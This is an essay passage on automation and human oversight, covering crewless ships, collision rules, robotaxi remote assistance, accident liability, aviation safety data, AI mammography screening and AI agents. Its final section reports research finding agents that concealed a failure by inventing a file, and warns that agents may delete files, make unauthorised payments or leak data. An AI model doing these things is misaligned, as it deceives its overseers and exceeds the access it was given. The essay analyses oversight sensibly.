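DNV describes 2032 as the earliest date and reports that IMO may have to revisit the schedule. IMO may also adopt the binding version before it has finished collecting experience. Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, argues that regulators should study near misses and failed attempts to take over, because counting voyages without accidents would reveal little. This is good advice, since a few dozen ships on easy routes could sail for years without an accident and without showing whether their operators could cope with one.

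### Three cargo ships and two survey vessels

The best-known autonomous cargo ship, the Yara Birkeland, still has people on its bridge. The electric container ship carries fertiliser 11 nautical miles from a factory at Porsgrunn in Norway to the port of Brevik. Its owner, Yara, says it first made the trip autonomously, under human supervision, in March 2023. About a year later it still had three people on board, which the company attributed to regulatory issues. It had started with five, according to Kongsberg, which supplied the technology, and was due to drop to two when the technician moved ashore.

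Staff at a centre in Horten watch the Yara Birkeland and two other ships, Marit and Therese, which the food wholesaler ASKO uses to cross the Oslofjord. They deal with technical faults, send out engineers and can take over the steering. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that Massterly, the company that operates the ships, received approval in July 2025 to operate one ship from shore and in October 2025 to give each operator two. The company began a trial with three in February 2026. On the first three-ship shift, the operator worked with bridge teams on all three vessels.

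The trial can therefore show whether one person can follow three ships, but not whether that person could manage them alone. Krogness reports in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that Marit was built to cross without a crew but, while awaiting final approval, carries two people who can take control.

Reach Subsea, a Norwegian company, maps and inspects the seabed with two 24-metre vessels that now sail with nobody on board in the North Sea and off Australia. In *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord* (Fenstad, 2026), one of its vice-presidents says the company had to convince the authorities that its control was at least as good as on a crewed ship.

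The new Code does not clearly cover any of these vessels. The Norwegian cargo ships stay in national waters, and SOLAS mainly covers international voyages. The survey vessels are too small. Governments can still apply the Code to them, and some of the experience IMO needs will presumably have to come from ships like these.

Remote control saves a cargo company little money if each ship still needs a full crew ashore. A European research project is therefore designing screens that show an operator only the most important information about each ship. Krogness explains that when a ship has a problem, the system alerts the operator and switches to a full view of that ship. If several ships have problems at once, another crew takes over some of them.

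The arrangement makes good use of people's time, but an operator who has seen only a summary will not yet understand the situation when the full view appears. The ship therefore has to detect any problem early enough for the operator to catch up. The Royal Majesty's equipment failed to detect its problem for a day and a half.

### Two ships on crossing courses

Under the Code, autonomous ships must obey the same collision regulations as other ships and have no privileges over them. The regulations date from 1972 and were written for officers who could see and interpret their surroundings, although the basic case is easy to calculate.

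Suppose an autonomous cargo ship, A, is heading north at 12 knots in clear weather. Another ship, B, is 3 nautical miles ahead of A and 3 miles to its right, heading west at the same speed. Both will reach the same point in 15 minutes. B's compass bearing from A stays the same as the ships get closer, which is a sign of a risk of collision under Rule 7. Under Rule 15, A must keep out of the way because B is on its right, and must avoid crossing ahead of B if it can. Under Rule 17, B must hold its course and speed.

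A can turn right and pass behind B. When two ships on a collision course have equal speeds, the turn separates them by

*d* = *R* × sin(*θ*/2)

where *R* is the distance between them when A turns, *θ* is the angle of the turn and *d* is the closest they will then come. They are now 4.24 miles apart, so a turn of 30 degrees gives 4.24 × sin 15°, or about 1.1 miles. If A waits seven and a half minutes, the distance halves and it must turn about 62 degrees to pass at the same distance.

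A program can act instantly to avoid another ship, but deciding how much action is enough is harder. The collision rules require action that is early, large enough for the other ship to notice, and sufficient to pass at a safe distance, but they give no figures. A designer might choose a passing distance of one mile and a course change of 30 degrees, which would suit the open sea but be absurd in the approaches to a busy port.

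The decision is harder if the autonomous ship is B. Rule 17 makes B hold its course at first, allows it to act once A is clearly not giving way, and requires it to act when A can no longer prevent the collision alone. The rule doesn't say how to recognise either moment. If B turns too soon, it may counteract a manoeuvre that A was about to make. Ships have no equivalent of the messages that two TCAS units exchange to choose opposite directions.

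The program also has to identify what kind of vessel B is. If B is on A's left, A normally holds its course. But if B is a trawler with its nets out, Rule 18 requires A to keep clear. By day, such a trawler should show two black cones, one above the other, but a camera may not make them out at three miles, and some crews forget to hoist them. In fog, when the ships cannot see each other, a different rule applies and neither has the right to hold its course.

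### A third ship

Now a faster ship, C, is half a mile to A's right and half a mile behind it, heading north at 14 knots. C is overtaking A, so C must keep clear and A must hold its course and speed. But A must still keep clear of B. The rules are written for pairs of ships, so they give A two conflicting duties with no order of priority.

The 30-degree turn that would have dealt with B would now bring A within about 300 metres of C in six minutes. Turning left would take A across B's bow, which it should avoid under Rule 15. A could slow to 6 knots instead. If that takes five minutes, B will pass about 1.1 miles ahead, and C will get past sooner. Rule 8 supports slowing down to avoid a collision, but A would break its duty to C to keep its speed, and B might not notice a change of speed as readily as a turn.

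A could also wait a minute or two. C also has B on its right and should soon turn right to pass behind it, which would give A room to do the same. But if C's officer has not seen B, A will have wasted that time.

Rule 2 has to settle the matter. Under it, nothing in the regulations excuses a ship for neglecting a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or by the special circumstances of the case. Most officers would probably slow down early and radio both ships to say so, because this leaves everyone the most room. But the right answer depends on facts beyond the geometry, such as how quickly A slows down, whether C seems to be paying attention, and whether there is shallow water nearby.

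A programmer who has thought of this encounter can easily write a rule for it, but the number of other possible encounters grows quickly with each additional ship. An optimiser like the one in ACAS X could instead score possible manoeuvres, with penalties for coming close to another ship, surprising it or breaking a rule. Somebody would still have to decide how bad it is to surprise C compared with passing close to B. After a collision, a court would apply the standard of a competent seaman, which may differ from the one in the program.

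### Tests at sea and in simulation

Software has handled real traffic with a crew standing by. In early 2022 a Japanese project sent the container ship Suzaku on a round trip of about 790 kilometres from Tokyo Bay, and software did nearly all the navigation. Orca AI, which supplied part of the system, counted 107 manoeuvres to avoid other ships. Tokyo Bay is among the busiest waters in the world, so this was a serious test. But by the rule of three, even 107 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 3%. The absence of collisions also does not show that an experienced officer would have approved of every turn, since the officers of the other ships were avoiding collisions too.

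Researchers can test many more encounters in simulation. They often use a set of 22, devised by the Japanese researcher Hayama Imazu in 1987, with up to three other ships. The set lets them compare programs, but the other ships usually keep to a fixed course. Real officers react, sometimes wrongly, so a program that does well against ships that never turn may do worse against one that swerves.

### Cars that ask for help

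Driverless taxi companies have more experience of remote help than ship operators do. Waymo's helpers give advice but do not drive the cars. When a car's software cannot interpret something, such as cones that might or might not close a lane, it sends a helper a question with the car's camera pictures. The helper answers or suggests a path, and the software decides whether and how to follow the advice. Because the software still controls braking and steering, a slow link delays the car but does not usually cause a crash.

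A wrong answer from a remote helper can still do harm. In January 2024, according to press reports, a Waymo helper mistakenly told a car in San Francisco to go through a red light. A moped rider who was starting across the junction braked and fell, but the car and the moped did not collide.

Kyle Vogt, the chief executive of Waymo's rival Cruise, which General Motors has since closed, said in 2023 that its cars sent a request for help every four or five miles and were receiving help 2% to 4% of the time. He said that many cars resolved the problem before anyone answered. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had roughly 70 helpers on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

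Such ratios work as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each needing help 2% of the time. On average 20 need it at once, and if the requests are independent, 40 helpers will almost always be enough. But if a single event stops 300 cars, most will have to wait.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 customers and put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo's driverless cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to a human helper to confirm. Waymo said afterwards that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited in the road and added to the traffic jams, and Waymo suspended the service.

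Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. One car could safely stop to ask, but hundreds of cars doing it at once made a bad situation worse. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with less help. This will probably prevent the same jam, but the software now makes a decision that a person used to check.

If one ship has an engine fault, a second crew at the control centre can take over another ship. The second crew will be less help if a storm or false satellite signals affect the whole fleet, because it will be busy too. A centre should therefore base its staffing on the worst event its ships might share, or show that each ship can stay safe by itself until someone is free.

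### Who answers for an accident

The Code makes it easy to name the person responsible for a crewless ship, but that person may have had little control over what happened. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who could do little about it. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in Elish's view the operator takes the blame in a way that protects the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France 447, because public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them poorly prepared.

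A death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 partly fits her argument. An Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. US investigators found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

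However, Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and the investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. The case supports Elish's claim about who gets the blame better than her claim that the person blamed had little control. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a machine in which she rarely had to intervene, and did little to make sure she kept watching.

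Defenders of existing law reply that victims can sue the manufacturer under product liability, whether or not an operator made a mistake. A new EU directive makes this easier for products sold from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and lets a court presume a defect if the technology is so complex that the victim would have great difficulty proving one. This is a good answer to the question of who pays but only a partial answer to Elish, because a prosecutor can still charge the operator while the manufacturer's insurer compensates the family. The directive covers injuries and damage to private property but not business losses, so it would not help a shipping company if an autonomous ship sank one of its vessels.

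Licensing the operating company addresses her objection more directly. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in late 2027, an authorised company answers for how its self-driving car behaves. A person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. If the car needs nobody in that seat, a licensed operator must oversee it and deal with breakdowns. The organisation that decides how many cars each helper watches is then responsible, and a regulator can withdraw its licence. The scheme's weakness is that the regulator has to notice a shortage of helpers before an accident reveals it.

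Shipping has no such scheme yet. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships*, reports that IMO's earlier review listed liability, the master's role and the duties of remote operators among the unresolved questions. The Code deals with the master and the operators, but Neves da Luz points out that it creates no rules on liability. Under the collision convention of 1910, which many countries still apply, each ship pays in proportion to its fault, and if nobody was at fault each bears its own loss. A court may therefore have to decide whether the ship is at fault when its software steers badly but the owner and master did everything required of them.

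Neves da Luz sees more risk of a "capability gap", in which a master is responsible without the information, time or authority to do the job, than of a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible. Elish has a similar concern. The Code requires ships to keep a detailed record of automated decisions and remote commands for at least 30 days. If an overloaded master ashore is blamed for a collision, that record could show whether the alert came in time for anyone to act on it.

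## Judging whether the precedent fits another expert job

Ships without crews and taxis without drivers are still vehicles, so much of what engineers learned from aircraft applies to them. Some people draw a wider lesson from aviation and apply it to doctors, lawyers and office workers. Their argument usually runs like this:

1. Flying an airliner used to depend on expert judgement.
2. Machines took over the work, one part at a time.
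3. Flying became much safer.
4. Other expert work is similar.
5. Machines can therefore take over other expert work safely too.

One example cannot prove a general rule, but the argument deserves a careful answer because its first three premises are largely true.

### Which parts the machines took over

The first two premises are mostly true of different parts of the job. Machines took over steering and position-finding almost completely, and engineers could define a correct answer for both. Pilots kept the decisions that no procedure settles, such as where to land an airliner that has lost both engines. Auto GCAS and Garmin Autoland make large decisions, but only in emergencies that their designers specified in advance.

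Supporters of the argument can reply that people stop calling a task judgement once a machine can do it. A navigator who trusted a clear star sight more than a hazy one was using judgement, and a Kalman filter now does much the same by arithmetic. This is a fair reply, so a task may turn out to be calculable even if experts can't explain how they do it. But somebody has to find the calculation first. Expert systems did well on a few carefully chosen tasks and then failed to spread to most others.

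Airliners also kept two pilots, and the European study could not show that flights would be as safe with one of them asleep. The precedent therefore applies to machines working with a trained crew.

### How much of the safety came from automation

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jet airliners into four generations by their equipment and gives the fatal accident rate for each.

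| Generation | New equipment | Examples | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, from 1952 | Dials, early autopilots | Comet, Boeing 707 | 2.45 |
| Second, from 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic thrust | Boeing 727, early 747s | 1.11 |
| Third, from 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management systems, terrain warnings | Boeing 757, all later 737s | 0.14 |
| Fourth, from 1988 | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | Airbus A320, Boeing 777 | 0.04 |

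Each figure is a ten-year average. The averages for the third and fourth generations end in 2025, but the first generation's dates from about 1981 and the second's from about 2008, after which too few of these aircraft were flying for Airbus to continue the series. Comparing 2.45 with 0.04 therefore also compares the airlines of the 1970s with today's. The third and fourth generations make a fairer comparison, and the newer aircraft have about a quarter to a third of the older ones' accident rate.

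Airbus has an interest in this result, since its aircraft made 79% of the fourth generation's flights in 2025. It counts the 737 MAX as third-generation, so the two crashes involving MCAS do not affect the fourth generation's rate. It also leaves out the June 2025 crash of an Air India Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet established the cause. Both choices favour the fourth generation, though both are defensible. The MAX has mostly conventional controls, and adding the Air India crash would raise the fourth generation's rate only to about 0.05.

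Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives each aircraft type's career rate of accidents that both killed someone and destroyed the aircraft. The 737 Next Generation, which Airbus puts in the third generation, has a rate of 0.08 per million departures. The original A320 family, in the fourth generation, has a rate of 0.07. These rates are based on 11 and 14 accidents, so the difference could easily be chance. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the A320, which entered service about ten years earlier, when flying was more dangerous. Still, the 737 Next Generation has a very similar record without the fly-by-wire envelope protection that the A320 has. The 737 MAX is newer than either and has a rate of 0.27 because of its two MCAS crashes.

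The best evidence for automation comes from particular kinds of accident. According to Airbus, the rate of fatal accidents in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground fell by 87% between the second generation of aircraft and the third, which introduced map displays and terrain warnings. Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* reports that fatal losses of control were 91% rarer in the fourth generation than in the third, and that fourth-generation aircraft had none in the last decade. Engineers designed the new equipment to prevent these accidents, so it probably caused much of the improvement. But the pilot still has to pull up after a terrain warning, so the 87% fall is evidence for giving experts better information and tells us little about replacing them.

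The 2025 accidents show why the overall gap between generations is harder to interpret. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted involved third-generation aircraft. A regional jet collided with an army helicopter near Washington, a 747 freighter left the runway in Hong Kong and hit a ground vehicle, and an MD-11 freighter lost an engine during takeoff from Louisville when the engine came off. Fly-by-wire controls probably would not have prevented any of them. According to Boeing, the two freighters were 32 and 34 years old, so part of the gap may come from the age of the aircraft and the kind of flying they do.

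Aviation also improved in other ways over the same decades. Engines became much more reliable. From the 1970s, airlines developed crew resource management, which trains pilots to share information and to challenge a captain who is making a mistake. Since 1976, NASA has run a system that lets US pilots report their errors in confidence. Airbus itself attributes a "notable part" of the improvement to regulation, safety culture and training.

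The airline matters as well as the aircraft. In 2025, airlines on the register of the industry's main safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. Well-run airlines may be more likely to seek the audit, so this doesn't prove that the audit works. But the difference is large, given that both groups mostly fly the same types of aircraft.

Automation very probably made flying safer, but nobody knows how much of the improvement it caused. The figures also don't show how safe the same aircraft would be without their pilots.

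### Five questions to ask about a job

The fourth premise, that other expert work is similar, is too vague to test across expert work in general. Aviation had several features that made its handovers easier to do safely, and anyone considering another job can ask whether that job has them.

1. Do people soon learn how a decision turned out? A bad landing is obvious at once, so engineers can compare a machine's decisions with their results.
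2. Does the work have a bounded operating domain? Regulators could approve automatic landing for certain runways and visibilities because they could state the conditions.
3. Is there a safe state? A crew can usually break off an approach and try again.
4. Do people report and share errors? One airline's accident can then lead every airline to change its procedures.
5. Can somebody specify the machine's task? Without a specification, a tester cannot say what counts as a failure.

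A "no" does not rule out automation, but it identifies a problem that the developer has to solve some other way.

The second question is easy to get wrong because a machine can look reliable where its makers developed it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a test of a model that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Independent researchers found that the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

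Even in aviation, the answer to the fourth question can be disappointing. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* says that the airlines' trade association is concerned that late accident investigations are holding back safety improvements.

The table gives rough answers for three kinds of work.

| | Air traffic control | Breast screening | General-purpose AI agents |
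|---|---|---|---|
| Quick outcomes? | Yes, usually within minutes | Partly; a missed cancer may take two years to appear | Depends on the task |
| Bounded domain? | Mostly, though storms and emergencies vary | Yes | Only if someone restricts the agent |
| Safe state? | Partly; aircraft can wait but must eventually land | Yes; two radiologists can read the image | Often, but some actions are irreversible |
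| Errors shared? | Yes | Yes, where registries record later cancers | Much less than in aviation |
| Task specified? | Yes for detecting conflicts, less so for emergencies | Yes | Mostly no |

### Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft at least a set distance apart, and software already helps them by predicting each aircraft's path and warning of conflicts. Engineers can specify this task in miles and feet, and radar soon shows whether a prediction was right. It is much harder to specify what a controller should do when a pilot declares an emergency in a crowded sector.

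Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use air traffic control as one of four examples of how to organise human oversight. They count oversight as effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. In the least demanding version, a person takes over when the AI fails. It is harder to spot and correct the AI's errors. The hardest goal is for the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone, because the person must also leave correct outputs unchanged.

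They divide the work among people who act on different timescales. A controller compares the AI's predictions with radar and other information, and may accept, change or ignore its advice, or switch a function off. A supervisor watches the workload across several sectors. Over weeks and months, engineers and experienced controllers study the logs. If a predicted path was wrong, for example, they can check which wind estimate the software used. Auditors check that everyone follows the regulations, and can demand evidence or suspend a system. Many organisations also keep a basic backup system that can do just enough to land every aircraft safely.

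This arrangement is sensible because the usual human in the loop, such as one controller with a few seconds to spare, cannot discover that a model has been getting slowly worse. But Gaube and colleagues describe how oversight should work and do not measure how well it does. They say it could fail because of heavy workload or unclear responsibilities, and both risks are realistic. The controller responsible for the aircraft at Überlingen, for example, was overloaded and working alone at night. An organisation therefore needs to check how its oversight works on an ordinary night shift, as well as how it is designed.

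### Breast screening with one radiologist instead of two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram separately. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could make the second reading unnecessary for most women. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, the software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also pointed out suspicious areas to the radiologists.

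The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022. According to Sánchez, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and had 44.2% less reading to do. Having one radiologist read an examination instead of two halves the work, so a 44.2% reduction implies that nearly nine in ten examinations went to a single radiologist.

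The researchers also checked for missed cancers by counting interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The result just meets that test, but it does not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

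Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so screening with AI support caught more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms.

The benefit of the extra detection is still somewhat uncertain. With AI support, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers appeared. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within two years. Finding some of them early was useful because they would have become dangerous later, but others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor this kind of overdiagnosis.

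Even so, the MASAI trial is better evidence than aviation usually has. Nobody could randomly assign 100,000 flights to one pilot or two, but a screening programme could run a randomised trial of that size and send any doubtful image to a second radiologist. MASAI's result resembles the change from three crew members to two. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial does not show that the software could work alone.

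### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and added, according to Inside Story, "It might be ten years".

Ten years later, US hospitals cannot find enough radiologists. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an economist's estimate that the number of working radiologists has grown by about 10% since the forecast. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. A recruitment site counted 7,469 vacancies in May 2026, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days.

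The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The advice was plainly bad, since following it would have made the shortage worse. The prediction is harder to judge. Hinton has since said he was talking only about analysing images. Radiologists also consult other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures, so software could become better at reading scans without being able to do the rest of the job.

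The employment figures are weak evidence about how well the software reads scans. The number of examinations rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI made scans faster and cheaper. The US public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so hospitals would need radiologists even if the software were more accurate. The number of training places also limits the number of radiologists, and demand could fall a long way before many lost their jobs.

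A machine can already do a narrower task without a specialist. Sánchez describes a trial in which software examined the eyes of 900 people with diabetes for damage to the retina. It caught 87.2% of cases and cleared 90.7% of the people without the condition, which met the targets agreed with the US regulator. The software answered one question about one kind of picture, a task much closer to an autopilot's than to a radiologist's whole job.

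### AI agents have no fixed task

A general-purpose AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that works through a job in many steps. It chooses which files to open, which websites to visit and which commands to run. The person who gave it the job is usually also supposed to supervise it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that this arrangement gradually makes people worse at supervising. It starts from Bainbridge's argument that automation removes the practice people need to take over. Agents add to the problem by asking for permission so often that users begin to approve requests without reading them, and by producing plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can review. Experienced programmers have been found to take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct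 because it passed its tests.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop that autopilots do not have. Developers often train models on people's approval, so if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward smooth summaries, which are easier to approve without thinking. A broken altimeter can mislead a pilot too, but altimeters are not trained on what pilots fail to notice. Researchers have also found agents that concealed a failure, for example by making up a file they could not obtain.

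The argument is plausible, but the evidence for its parts is uneven. Skitka's experiments showed that people follow wrong advice from machines. The evidence that people lose skills is weaker, because unaided detection fell among Polish colonoscopists but not in later studies elsewhere. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports, and present the feedback loop as a risk without showing that it has happened.

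Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions for a person to authorise. This is their reply to critics who might say that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It is a good reply for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or sending money, but less convincing for a draft that the user can read at leisure and throw away.

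Several of the proposed remedies would be familiar in aviation. An employer could plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether the supervisor catches them, rotate people between tasks, and have them do some of the work unaided. A system could also ask users to record their own answer before showing them the agent's, which would make the two more independent. But people may dislike such systems, since early evidence suggests that users prefer designs that let them rely on the machine too much.

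Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had drawn a similar lesson from aviation in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2024). They warned that reliance on automation can reduce vigilance and skill, and wanted designers to treat the user as the pilot, who keeps control and responsibility, with AI in a defined supporting role. This is a good principle for a program that suggests a paragraph, but it is harder to apply to an agent that works for hours, because the user is then responsible for work they took no part in.

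The biggest difference from aviation is that an AI agent with access to a company's computers can take an enormous number of actions, in any order. An autopilot has a fixed task, so it can do harm in only a few ways. Even MCAS had only one action, and engineers could have asked in advance what would happen if it occurred at the wrong time. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions before release, so engineers cannot grade every possible failure, as they do under the method regulators use for aircraft.

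Developers also cannot count on an agent to stay within its task, as they can with an autopilot, which cannot do anything else. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents may delete files without telling the user, make unauthorised payments or publish private data.

A company can reduce this difference by restricting the agent. It can give the agent copies of files instead of the originals, a short list of permitted commands and no access to payments, and enforce these limits with separate, simpler software. The agent then has something like an operating domain. But each restriction removes some of the flexibility that made a general-purpose agent worth using.

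### Whether general models cope better with surprises

That flexibility is also the best reason to think that aviation's history may be too pessimistic a guide. Earlier automation could handle only the situations its designers had foreseen. A system that stored only airports could not have suggested landing on the Hudson River, but a large language model might well suggest it, because it has learned from descriptions of rivers, ditchings and gliding aircraft. Similarly, MYCIN's rules did not include the reasons behind them, whereas a general model can usually explain why a medical rule exists and when a doctor might break it.

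Some evidence for this comes from medicine. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody had written diagnostic rules for it, and newer models are considerably more capable. If the result held in hospitals, giving the doctor the final say would sometimes make the decision worse, much as Meehl found when he compared clinicians with formulas.

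But someone had already examined these patients and decided which facts to write down, as in the test of MYCIN. In a cockpit emergency, the crew face conflicting warnings, strange noises and a shaking control column, and must work out which facts matter while flying the aircraft. Claude's route across Mars is also encouraging, because Claude was not built specifically to drive rovers. However, engineers had time to check and correct the route.

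Replaying famous emergencies would be a poor test, because a model's training data probably includes the accident reports. Asking a current model what the captain of Flight 1549 should have done may test only its recall of what he did. Landing on the Hudson also departed from every plan the airline had made for that flight, and a model with enough freedom to choose it could also depart from plans in ways nobody wanted. A useful trial would therefore give the model and human crews the same unpublished emergencies in a simulator, and count how often the model exceeded its authority as well as how often the aircraft landed safely.
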